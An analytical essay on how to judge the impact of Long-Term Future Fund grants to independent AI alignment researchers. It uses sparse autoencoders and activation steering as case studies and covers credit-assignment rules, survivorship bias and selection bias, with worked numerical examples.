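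Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would have written its October paper without the September paper. If Anthropic was already well on the way, there might be a 30% chance that it would publish within a month of the September paper. If it needed that paper in order to start, the chance is more like 1%, since two dozen people can't design, run and write up a project of that size in a few weeks. On these invented figures, the reader should now be about 97% sure that the October paper would have existed anyway (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01)).

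The interim report had come out ten months earlier, long enough for a lab to read it, change its plans and finish a paper. If Anthropic didn't need the report, the chance of its publishing when it did might again be 30%. If it did need the report, the chance might be 20%. Starting from the same even odds, the reader ends up with a 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60%, probability that Anthropic didn't need it. The dates are therefore much weaker evidence about the interim report's influence than about the September paper's.

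A forum comment by Tristan Hume of Anthropic is better evidence than the dates. Hume, who led an early version of the project that became *Towards Monosemanticity*, praised a post about sparse coding and wrote that he and his colleagues had been "working on very similar things". He said they were already using autoencoders on activations and were putting more of their effort into a more robust technique and into real data. His remarks about the post's artificial data match the interim report, so he was apparently replying to it. If so, Anthropic had started before the report appeared.

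But starting on an approach is different from committing to it. Anthropic's researchers also tried several classic dictionary learning methods and spent a lot of time trying to build models without superposition, which they gave up only after finding counterexamples. Bricken, who advocated for sparse autoencoders inside the company, was among those who replicated the interim report, and the outside result quite possibly helped him make his case. If so, Conjecture's work, and perhaps the replications by independent researchers, affected how soon the lab concentrated on the right method. Getting a result sooner can be valuable even if somebody else would have reached it later.

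Cunningham and colleagues also didn't need the October paper, since they published first. They did need Toy Models of Superposition, or something like it, because they and Sharkey's team both started from the problem of superposition. Cunningham's team and the October paper's team had a common starting point and read each other's drafts, so it is less surprising that they got similar results at a similar time. The gap of a few weeks is also hard to interpret, because teams in contact can hurry or delay a release when they know the other is nearly ready.

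### Activation steering from 2023 to 2025

Activation steering changes how a model behaves without retraining it. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting one list from the other gives a steering vector, v. When the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

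h′ = h + k × v

The number k sets the strength of the push. A negative k pushes the model the other way, and if k is too large the text stops making sense.

The idea that directions in a network's activity have meanings goes back further. Bricken and colleagues point to classic work by Tomas Mikolov and others on "vector arithmetic", in which adding and subtracting the lists of numbers that stand for words gives sensible results. In 2023 Alexander Turner and his co-authors used addition to change what the language model GPT-2-XL wrote. They published the results on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. Turner's team also studied a network that solves mazes.

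A direction found from a single pair of prompts is noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in tone, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in, and v includes all of these differences. Later in 2023, Nina Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, reduced this problem with a method called contrastive activation addition. They took many pairs of examples, with one example in each pair showing a behaviour and the other its opposite, and averaged the differences. The difference that the pairs share stays in the average, while accidental differences tend to cancel out.

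Anthropic's 2025 paper Persona Vectors uses the same basic operation for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. A language model writes the contrasting prompts from a description of the trait. The researchers then subtract the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. They use the resulting vector to steer a model, monitor it for the trait, and find training data likely to strengthen the trait.

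The steering method was public after Turner's post, so the labs had no reason to rediscover it, and the two-year gap before Persona Vectors doesn't show that they couldn't have invented it themselves. For sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's parallel project gives at least some idea of what would have happened without the independent researchers, but there's nothing comparable for steering.

By 2025 steering was a practical research tool, and a leading lab thought it worth developing. In 2026 it was still unclear how far anyone should rely on it to control a deployed model.

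### Grants for one topic and results in another

Turner's funding started well before anyone discussed here was working on steering. In early 2019 he was a third-year PhD student who supported himself by teaching, and he asked the LTFF for money to spend more time on alignment. He was studying how to stop an AI system from having large side effects on its surroundings. The fund manager who wrote up the grant thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and recommended the grant mainly because of how Turner went about his research.

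*April 2023*, the LTFF's report on the period from January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists Turner's later grants. The last two rows of the table come from the report by Zhang and colleagues.

| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Turner | When and why AI designs seek power | $30,000 |
| 2021 | Turner | Avoiding side effects | $30,000 |
| 2022 | Turner | Supplement to a research fellowship at CHAI | $31,500 |
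| 2023 | Turner's team | Steering vectors | $115,411 |
| 2023 | Turner | A year's research on how training shapes a model's values, and on model internals | $220,000 |
| 2023–24 | Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid | Turning the steering and maze posts into academic papers | $40,000 |
| 2023 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Support for interpretability and steering work by Team Shard, Turner's research group | $30,000 |

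Only about $185,000 of this was specifically for steering or for work that included it. The largest grant in the table, Turner's $220,000 stipend, didn't pay for the first steering results unless he was already relying on the promised money. ARM Fund, a later project by the same grantmakers, gives the award date as 1 January 2023 on its *Alexander Turner* page, but Bergal and colleagues mention the steering post as already published and say that the stipend hadn't yet gone out. The $40,000 for academic papers didn't pay for those first results either, since Zhang and colleagues say that the main research was complete when the fund made the grant.

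Smith's case is similar. In January 2022, nearly a year before the interim report, he had an LTFF grant to build language-model tools for alignment researchers. By October 2023 his grant was for sparse autoencoders.

There's a sensible case for funding people in this way, because a funder betting on a person's judgement may be hoping for a change of topic. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated Turner's stipend, still disagreed with most of Turner's choices of direction in 2023. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years, partly because Turner kept finding interesting things where Habryka had expected little.

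But the same reasoning makes it hard for the bet to fail, because the alumni rule counts a success on any topic. To test the claim that early grants led to activation steering, we'd need to know what Turner would have done as a PhD student with less time for research. He would still have been studying computer science, and he was already committed to alignment.

The LTFF's managers worried that better steering could make AI systems more commercially useful and so speed up their development. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, but a donor who shared the worry might count the same grants as harmful.

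### The credit rules applied to both lines

Turner is harder to classify than the sparse autoencoder grantees. The ARM Fund calls him an independent researcher on its page about him, but its *Grants* page lists him under Oregon State University, where he did his PhD. The 2022 supplement was for a 12-month fellowship at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, so a university may have been supporting him when he began working on steering. He clearly chose his own agenda, so he fits Wentworth's broad sense of independent, but he may not fit the narrow one.

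With that caveat, the five rules give these results.

| Credit rule | September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders | 2023 post on steering |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Mostly Anthropic, Conjecture and universities | Turner's team, with older academic roots |
| Work | Mostly grants, with help from companies | Mostly grants, perhaps with support from CHAI |
| Byline | Four organisations, plus one author with none | No institution |
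| Current employer | At least a fifth to Anthropic | Not established |
| Alumni | All to the LTFF, and all again to MATS | All to the LTFF |

Under the idea rule, Ana's funder got a fairly large share of the credit, but the independent researchers here get little. If the key idea was to use dictionary learning on a transformer, it belongs to Yun, Olshausen and their co-authors. If it was to use dictionary learning against superposition, it belongs to Anthropic, and if it was to concentrate on sparse autoencoders, Conjecture has the best claim. The grantees' own ideas came later, in how they applied and tested the method. Under the work rule, the September paper is largely a success for independent grants. The two rules agree much more closely on steering, if Turner counts as independent.

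MATS lists the September paper as the work of its fellow Cunningham and reports 1,062 citations for it. If the five authors share these equally, each gets about 212, and authors with two affiliations split their share between them. The byline rule then gives EleutherAI about 425 citations, Apollo Research 212, and MATS and the Bristol centre 106 each, while Huben's 212 go to no organization. Under that rule, only a fifth of the paper counts as independent research, although four of its five authors were on grants.

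Under the current-employer rule, Cunningham's 212 citations go to Anthropic, assuming he still works there. Anthropic's share is larger if Zhang is right that it hired more than one LTFF grantee, and if the others also helped write this paper. Under the alumni rule, the LTFF, which paid three of the authors, and MATS each get all 1,062 citations. The LTFF could also be credited for Cunningham through MATS, which it gave $316,000 in 2022.

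Inconsistent names make credit hard to trace even before anyone applies a rule for assigning it. The conference version of the paper lists Huben first (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), so later papers cite the same work under two names. Logan Smith, the LTFF grantee, appears as Riggs in the original version and Smith in the conference version, so someone looking for "Smith" in the original author list wouldn't find him.

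Steering has the biggest gap in the table because the grant records don't show whether Turner, Thiergart or MacDiarmid later joined a lab. The method did reach a lab, since Persona Vectors uses it. That paper counts for Anthropic under the byline rule, but under the idea rule part of it counts for Turner's team and for Panickssery and her co-authors, whether or not any of them joined the company.

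## Researchers and projects that disappear from the record

A rule can only divide credit for work that somebody can find. Turner, Cunningham and their co-authors are easy to trace because other researchers still use their results. Many other people have received grants, but a reader who starts from well-known papers will never come across most of them.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a group by only the members that remain visible. For example, mutual funds that perform badly tend to close, so the funds still open today have a better average record than the full set of funds people could have bought ten years ago.

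### Three ways to lose sight of a grantee

Some grantees publish nothing that a search can find. Some leave for unrelated work, and people stop thinking of them as alignment researchers. Others join a lab, and most people then count them as lab researchers.

Suppose a fund supports ten independent researchers for a year, and we know how many units of useful research each produces. Three publish nothing and produce nothing. Two produce one unit each and then leave the field. Another two produce ten units each, and labs hire them. The last three produce two units each and stay independent.

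| Whom the reader counts | People | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the fund supported | 10 | 2.8 |
| Leaving out the three who published nothing | 7 | 4.0 |
| Leaving out the two who left the field as well | 5 | 5.2 |
| Leaving out the two whom labs hired as well | 3 | 2.0 |

A donor who remembers only the five people still in the field will think the grants were nearly twice as productive as they were. A critic who looks only at today's independent researchers will get too low a figure, as happens under the current-employer rule. There's no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel out. The last step might even have raised the average if labs had hired for programming skill and taken two of the weaker researchers.

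If Zhang is right that Anthropic hired some of the sparse autoencoder grantees, a survey of today's independent researchers would miss those people, even though their work is among the best known that the LTFF funded.

In the invented example, the three people who published nothing had also produced nothing. It's hard to tell whether that's true of real grantees who published nothing, as the main public review of the LTFF's early grants found.

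### Sempere's review of the 2018 and 2019 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere followed up on the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He published the review in June 2021, so every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in each round, suggested the project.

Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He mostly didn't contact the grantees, partly to save time and partly to see how much he could learn without asking them. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, where he perceived a conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

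| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The review's great strength is that Sempere began with a complete list and kept people in the table even when he couldn't find them. His count of 28 grants matches the fund's own announcements. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) lists five grants, and its *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 that the fund paid and two more that it recommended but private donors covered.

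Most of the grants in those announcements had little to do with independent alignment research. None of the five November grants paid an individual to do it. Four of the 21 April grants did, at $30,000 each, and one of those went to Turner, then a PhD student. The rest of the April money went to things like a forecasting website, a biosecurity summit and a study of the psychology of effective altruism. The largest grant, $150,000, went to CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops on rationality.

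Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, and neither is about a researcher. One covers Robert Miles, whose alignment videos averaged about 20,000 views when he got the grant and 107,000 over the next two years, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. The other covers a grant to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere rated it as successful as expected, based largely on the organiser's account of how the money had kept the centre open.

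He kept the other assessments private because he thought most grantees had taken sensible risks and a public verdict of failure could hurt them, especially if he was wrong. The policy is considerate, but it means an outsider can't tell from the published table whether all, some or none of the four alignment researchers were among the successes.

When readers asked which kinds of grant had worked, Sempere replied that individuals pursuing research had mostly done "legibly well", and that those who hadn't seemed to have vaguer plans. He added that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. His answer is weak evidence that grants to individual researchers work, since it also covers research on subjects other than alignment and nobody else can check it.

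Sempere rated each grant against its own aims, asking whether it had achieved the purpose in the fund's written rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. An ambitious research programme could fail this test and still have contributed more than a few months of textbook study that passed easily. As one reader pointed out, the table is consistent with a single grant having produced almost all of the value. The share of successes therefore doesn't show how much research the money bought, and it isn't comparable to, say, the share of a lab's projects that work out.

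### What the missing grants could change

Even as a measure of how often grants met expectations, Sempere's table gives a range rather than a single number, because data on some grants is missing. We get the lower bound by assuming that every missing grant failed, and the upper bound by assuming that every one succeeded.

| Treatment of the missing grants | Successes | Grants counted | Success rate |
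|---|---|---|---|
| The six with little information all failed | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| The six are left out | 11 | 17 | 65% |
| The six all succeeded | 17 | 23 | 74% |
| The six and the five skipped grants all failed | 11 | 28 | 39% |
| The six and the five skipped grants all succeeded | 22 | 28 | 79% |

Leaving the six out, as at least one reader of the review did, assumes that grantees who are hard to find did as well, on average, as those who are easy to find. People who do good research usually want others to read it, so 65% is probably too high for the 23.

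The opposite assumption, that silence means failure, also looks wrong. Sempere was initially inclined to make it, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a number of people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find, or hard for an outsider to assess. He doesn't say how many. The rate for the 23 is therefore probably between 48% and 65%, but this is a judgement about how researchers behave, and the strict bounds are still 48% and 74%.

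Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than almost every figure in the table. He doesn't explain the phrase, but he may have meant the share of money rather than the share of grants. The grants that met or beat expectations received 41% of the money he classified, or 33% if we count the skipped grants as failures. These shares are lower than the shares by number because the grants with little information were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the other 17.

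He found the result "intuitively disappointing", although he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that too many of the grants had gone well for the fund to be taking enough risk. The success rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%, a range wide enough to support quite different views of the fund.

### Lists of successes and lists of failures

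People who want to judge the fund more quickly often look at examples. When Asya Bergal stepped down as its chair in 2023, she named seven public grantees who stood out to her:

- Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company
- AXRP, a podcast about alignment research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting project
- David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety
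- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment
- SERI MATS, as MATS was then called

Bergal's post was mostly about what the fund could have done better, and she wanted to make clear that she still thought well of it. She wasn't trying to estimate a success rate, but donors often see only a list like this one. By her count, the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Her seven names are equal to about 2% of the 297 grants in those two periods alone. She could have written the same list whether the other grants had all succeeded or all failed.

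Miles is both on Bergal's list and among the successes in Sempere's table, but only the table has a category for grantees who spent the money and were never heard from again. Open Philanthropy's survey also leaves out such people, because it covers those already doing promising work in the field.

Some grantees are missing from the public record from the start. As chair, Bergal ended the rule that every grant had to be made public, because she thought the change would attract better applications. She may have been right, but an outsider repeating Sempere's review on later rounds could no longer start with a complete list of grants.

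Critics can make the same mistake by judging the success rate from a few conspicuous failures, which are no better a guide than Bergal's seven successes. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post from June 2024, is mainly about a $100,000 grant for a video game on AI safety that had not appeared after almost two years. Its author found other disappointments in the fund's database, including independent researchers whose grants had led to no published papers. The fund manager who had evaluated the game agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, and said that most early-stage projects of that kind produce nothing.

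Requiring published papers is also too strict a test for alignment research, because so much of it appears on forums. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, and 45% had written one. Turner's first steering results would have failed this test in the months after he posted them.

A fund manager replied to the video-game complaint, saying that grantees send progress reports every six months. The fund therefore knew more than anyone could find by searching. Another person at the fund wrote that it had paid for some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results.

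### How many people leave the field

A grantee can also do good work and then give up alignment research. Fellowship programmes have tried harder than the LTFF to measure how often this happens, and their figures look encouraging.

In the 2024 survey, which covered MATS's first four programmes, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, with 49% working or interning on it and 29% doing it independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were still doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were.

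The true figure is probably below 78%, because people who have moved on to other work have less reason to fill in a form about alignment. It's hard to say how far below, though neither extreme is likely. Some people who were struggling to stay in the field did respond, including one who had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found short-term grants too stressful to go back to.

MATS reported that 1.4% of survey respondents, or one person out of 72, were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). According to a correction to the survey, two more alumni from the same programmes gave the same answer in September 2024, too late for the main analysis. Adding them would raise the figure to 4.1%, but MATS argued that this would also be misleading because other alumni had replied late too.

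For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by looking up 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS. He found that around 80% still worked in AI safety, but called the result preliminary. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and relied on AI tools and his own judgement to classify people.

Clay's bigger problem was that he could only include people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he estimated make up between a third and a half of all alumni. If they make up half, the share of all alumni still in the field could be from 40% to 90%, and if they make up a third, from 27% to 93%. People who have gone back to ordinary software jobs may well leave an AI safety fellowship off their profiles, while people who want another job in the field have good reason to mention it.

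A later MATS survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents, but participation was again voluntary. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of MATS data, the replies are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

There is even less evidence about LTFF grantees. An EA Forum commenter spent about 20 minutes looking up some 18 people who had received early-career grants from the fund. At least 14 were doing relevant work, and the commenter couldn't tell what the other four were doing. Between 78% and 100% were therefore doing relevant work, which is a good result, but the commenter didn't explain how these people were chosen from the hundreds the fund has paid.

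### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Checking whether the people who drop out are weaker researchers requires knowing who was there before anybody left. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) uses such data on young scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a very large public funder of biomedical research. The data include every application for the NIH's R01 grants, which paid about $1.3 million over five years on average.

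The study covered NIH grant applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the agency within the previous three years. Reviewers scored each application, and the scores largely determined which were funded. It compared 561 people who scored just well enough for funding with 623 who just missed. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on ten measures, including earlier publications and citations.

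A year later, the share of near misses still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower than the share of near winners, and the gap was about the same in year seven. The researchers also compared applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity, and estimated that narrowly missing funding once led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the system over the next ten years.

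Among those who stayed, though, the near misses had more highly cited papers. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were in the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers, and a similar gap remained in the next five. The near misses also had about $270,000 less NIH money per person over the first five years.

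Survivorship bias is an obvious explanation for why the near misses did better. If rejection drove out the weaker scientists, the average among those left would rise even if nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing near winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed those with the fewest hits and the most papers, to raise the group's hit rate as much as possible. The near misses still did better under this assumption, which is similar to a bound because it was the least favourable to the researchers' own result.

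Dropout alone can't easily explain the gap, as a rough calculation shows. If all near winners published the same number of papers and we removed one in eight of them, none of whom had a hit, the hit rate for the rest would rise from 13.3% to 15.2%, still below 16.1%. The actual test was harsher because it removed people with many papers.

The researchers concluded that dropout may explain part of the difference but not all, and that some people may really have improved after the setback. They checked whether the near misses had moved to new topics, found better-known collaborators or changed institution, but these factors didn't explain the difference. Greater effort might explain it, but the researchers couldn't show this with their data.

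The higher hit rate among near misses who stayed active doesn't show that rejection helped the group as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 near winners and 78 of every 100 near misses stayed active, and that people who left produced nothing. At the hit rates above, the full group of near misses would have about 5% more hits in total than the full group of near winners, compared with a 21% advantage per paper among those who stayed.

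People who leave the NIH system may be doing good science elsewhere. The researchers counted a scientist as active if they applied for or received NIH grants, so someone who moved to a drug company could count as gone. They got the same results when they defined active scientists as those still publishing, but that definition would still miss anyone who does unpublished research for a company.

The study is a reason to be careful when drawing conclusions from rejected LTFF applicants. We know about the commenter on Wentworth's post because he persisted after the fund turned him down. Comparing grantees with rejected applicants who are still publishing would make the fund's grants look less useful than they were, because those applicants are unusually determined.

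The numbers may not apply to LTFF applicants. The NIH applicants already had years of scientific training, and many presumably kept a university salary when the NIH turned them down. An LTFF applicant may have no other way to pay the rent while doing research, so rejection could easily push out a larger share. Wang and colleagues also say they can't be sure how far their results apply to people who missed the funding cutoff by a wide margin.

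### A register fixed at the date of award

The best protection against survivorship bias is to record who is in the group before anyone knows the outcomes. A funder can do this by keeping a register of every grantee, with each entry made on the day of the award and not changed afterwards.

Ana's entry would give the size of her grant, the topic she proposed and what would count as success. It would also record that she was leaving a software job and hadn't published any alignment research yet. After one, three and five years, somebody would add what she had produced, including unpublished work, and where she was working. When the lab hires her, her listed employer changes, but she stays in the group of people who started on grants. She also stays in that group if she goes back to software or stops answering emails, though her outcome may then have to be recorded as "unknown".

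Entries with unknown outcomes need to count in the total. A funder with 100 grantees, 50 known successes and 20 unknowns should report a success rate of 50% to 70%. It could narrow the range by picking ten of the 20 at random and searching hard for them, which would take much less work than pursuing everyone.

The register should keep a grantee's original topic even if the grantee drops it. Otherwise, every change of plan will look intentional. A rigid evaluator, though, would have marked Turner down for later moving away from side effects, the topic of his first grant. Sempere's rule handles such changes better because it accepts something similarly valuable in place of the original plan.

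BlueDot, a training programme, has already done something close to this. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* starts from all 342 people who were offered a place on an introductory course. The organisers used application forms to estimate that 18 of them, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. They then checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of such work. People with no online presence can still look like failures, but people who wouldn't answer a survey stay in the total, and the 18 already in the field aren't counted as new recruits.

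Funders rarely do this, partly because of the cost. In the discussion of the video-game grant, one commenter thought that spending 2% to 8% of the fund's budget on evaluation would be reasonable, but doubted that donors would like it. Another suggested a cheaper system, in which grantees would automatically be shown their original application on a form and report how well they met their goals, and a person would audit some of the answers at random. The audits would matter because grantees who hope for a second grant have a reason to overstate how well the first one went.

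Protecting grantees' privacy is harder. Sempere was right that a public list of failures could be cruel, and some people would turn down a grant if it meant they might be listed. A funder could instead give the full register to an outside evaluator and publish only totals for each type of grant. Even totals could identify individuals when a category has only four people, as in April 2019, so the evaluator might have to combine several years.

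The LTFF could still supply much of the material for a register from its grant records and years of progress reports. When EA Funds announced the closure, it explained what would happen to the remaining money and pending applications but didn't mention any follow-up of past grantees. Compiling the register will get harder as grantees change jobs and email addresses and the managers who remember them leave.

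A fuller register would also include the people the fund turned down. Wang and colleagues could count the scientists who disappeared after narrowly missing a grant only because the NIH had kept rejected applications.

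## Strong applicants get the grants, and strong grantees get the jobs

Even a complete register, including everyone the LTFF turned down, would not by itself show how much the grants helped. Suppose it showed that grantees had gone on to do far more research than rejected applicants. The money might explain some of that difference, but the fund was also trying to pick good researchers. If it had any success, its grantees would have done better than the rejected applicants even without the money.

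Selection bias is the part of the gap between funded and unfunded people that would exist even if nobody received a grant. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(grant) and Y(no grant), and the gap splits exactly into two parts:

average Y(grant) of the funded − average Y(no grant) of the unfunded

= [average Y(grant) of the funded − average Y(no grant) of the funded]

\+ [average Y(no grant) of the funded − average Y(no grant) of the unfunded]

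The first bracket is the grant's effect on the people who got grants, and the second is selection bias. The equation always holds because the funded group's average Y(no grant) is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out. That average is the only quantity here that nobody can observe, because it is a counterfactual.

### A fund with 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for grants. Thirty are strong researchers who would each produce 10 units of research without a grant and 12 with one. The other 70 are ordinary researchers who would each produce 2 units without a grant and 4 with one, so a grant adds 2 units whoever receives it. The funder can afford 30 grants and judges applicants fairly well, so it funds 24 of the strong applicants and 6 of the ordinary ones.

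The 30 grantees average 10.4 units ((24 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 30), and the 70 rejected applicants average 2.7 ((6 × 10 + 64 × 2) / 70), a gap of 7.7 units. Without the money, the grantees would still have averaged 8.4 units, so the grants account for 2 units of the gap and selection bias for the other 5.7. A donor who credits the whole gap to the grants will overestimate their effect by a factor of nearly four.

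The bias grows with the funder's skill, as the same pool of applicants shows under three different funders.

| How the funder chooses | Strong grantees | Funded average | Unfunded average | Gap | Grant effect | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws names from a hat | 9 of 30 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Judges fairly well | 24 of 30 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Never makes a mistake | 30 of 30 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

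The funder that never makes a mistake has the most impressive record, but its effect is the hardest to measure. In the middle row, someone who could tell strong applicants from ordinary ones could compare the 24 strong grantees with the six strong applicants the funder rejected, and get the right answer (12 against 10). The perfect funder didn't reject any strong applicants, so there is nobody to compare its grantees with.

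Studies of ordinary science funding have the same ambiguity. In *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) looked at peer reviewers' quality scores for 113,877 articles from the 2021 REF. They found that funded research tended to score higher in every field and for all the largest funders, even after allowing for team size. They point out that this could be because funding improves research or because better researchers win funding.

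### What the LTFF selected on

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned down most applicants. In 2020 it made 34 grants from 211 applications, or 16%. In the year to March 2023 it made 263 from 878, or 30%, according to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the fund had become less selective, since the applicants may have been better. The rate also depends on which applications are counted. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 54% for a round in late 2021, but they exclude applications that managers rejected at an early stage.

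These counts cover everything the fund supported, but the managers' published reasons for grants to individuals show that prior output was one thing they looked for. According to the May 2021 report from EA Funds, Wentworth got his grant partly because of his "huge amount of high-quality work", and four of the six managers gave his application the maximum score. Gleave particularly liked Shimi's literature review on what it means for a system to have goals. In the fund's April 2019 round, Habryka was impressed that Turner had worked through mathematics textbooks in public, asked for feedback early and quickly made original contributions.

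Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announcement that, because of his doubts about Turner's topic, he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large, without endorsements from other alignment researchers he trusted.

Some of the reasons were more personal. Alex Zhu, another manager in that round, recommended three people for $30,000 each to do independent AI safety research, partly because he learned a lot whenever he talked to them. He had founded a software company with one of the three. Habryka recommended $20,000 for a researcher who lived in the same group house. He disclosed this, and added that he hadn't seen externally verifiable evidence that clearly showed the person's competence.

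Prior output causes the most trouble for an evaluator, because people who have already done good work will probably do more of it with or without a grant. This is true in other fields too. According to *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment*, early-career applicants for a major European grant reported about three to five publications a year, so a young scientist already has to be excellent to win one. The effect of personal acquaintance is less clear. If a grantmaker's friends are no better at research than strangers, choosing them adds no selection bias through ability. But people who know grantmakers may also get attention for their work, or a job, more easily.

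The bias can also run in the other direction. Gleave was often hesitant to fund PhD students because he thought most talented ones could find money elsewhere, so those who applied to the LTFF were disproportionately ones other funders had rejected. Comparing the fund's PhD students with PhD students in general might therefore make the grants look worse than they were. But applying can also be a sign of quality. Thelwall and colleagues describe a study of a German biomedical funder in which winners received more citations than rejected applicants, and both groups received more than people who hadn't applied. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the comparison group.

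### When finding people is the service

A funder might reasonably object to its good judgement being treated as a source of error. If nobody else would have noticed these people, finding them is a large part of what the funder does for the field. The Transformative AI Fund team makes a similar case for accepting applications from anyone. They write in the EA Funds launch post that they expect many of their best grants to be for things they wouldn't have known to ask for.

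This argument has force when rejected applicants would have given up research. Suppose six of the 24 strong grantees would have gone back to software for good and produced no research if the fund had turned them down. The grant is then worth 12 units for each of those six, and the average effect across all 30 grantees rises from 2 to 4. This extra value is part of the grant effect, not selection bias, so the funder still gets credit for it. But the observed gap is 7.7 in either case, so nobody can tell from it whether the fund saved six research careers or none.

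In the original example, where nobody would have given up, thirty grants add 60 units of research whether the funder chooses perfectly or at random. Choosing well adds something only if strong people gain more from a grant than ordinary people do, or if the choice itself is useful, for example because other funders and employers learn from it whom to take seriously.

A grantmaker can also find a researcher whom someone else ends up paying. In late 2021 the LTFF's managers recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth, but they thought some of the work might fall outside what a charity could support, so they passed the grant to a private funder, who paid it. Wentworth already had a strong reputation, though, so other funders probably would have noticed him anyway.

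The same round included a $45,000 grant for Aysajan Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, which is closer to a test of discovery. Habryka had little information about Eziz and recommended the grant mainly because he wanted more people working with Wentworth. If a grantee like Eziz does well, an evaluator has less reason to attribute the success to an existing record.

Even if the LTFF was good at finding people, that only partly supports the independent model, because a small prize or a short paid trial might identify the same researchers without a year of funded solo work.

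### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity, which Wang and colleagues used to study NIH applicants, deals with selection by using the funder's own cut-off. Suppose a funder scores applicants from 0 to 100 and funds everyone who scores 70 or more. Applicants are spread evenly over the scale. Without a grant, each would produce units of research equal to a tenth of their score, and a grant adds 2 units. The evaluator doesn't know either of these amounts, and proceeds as follows.

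1. Collect the score and the later output of every applicant, funded or not.
2. Plot output against score. Output rises with score on both sides of the cut-off, because reviewers can partly tell who is good.
3. Fit one line to the applicants a little below 70 and another to those a little above.
4. Extend both lines to exactly 70. The lower one arrives at 7 units and the upper one at 9.
5. Take the jump between them, 2 units, as the estimate of the grant effect.

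A plain comparison of everyone the funder paid with everyone it didn't would give 10.5 against 3.5, a gap of 7.

The method relies on luck near the cut-off. Whether somebody scores 69 or 70 may depend on which reviewer they got, so the people just above and just below should be much the same apart from the grant. The method fails if reviewers know the cut-off and raise their favourites' scores to clear it. Even when it works, it measures the effect only for borderline applicants, not for someone like Wentworth, whose scores were close to the maximum.

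The calculation needs an adjustment if rejected applicants find money elsewhere. Suppose half the people just below 70 get an equivalent grant from another funder, and the jump in output is only 1 unit. Crossing the cut-off then raises the chance of having a grant by 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%, so the effect of a grant is 1 / 0.5, or 2 units. To make this adjustment, the evaluator has to know which applicants got grants from other funders.

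### Three studies of science grants

Jacob and Lefgren used regression discontinuity to study the effect of NIH grants. According to *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, their data covered all the training and standard grant proposals the agency received from 1980 to 2000. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, report that Jacob and Lefgren found a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years.

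That apparently poor return on grants that can exceed $1 million may understate the effect of funding, because scientists who narrowly miss an NIH grant can apply again or look for money elsewhere. If many did, the study compared an NIH grant with the next best source of money, and having some money rather than none could have a much larger effect.

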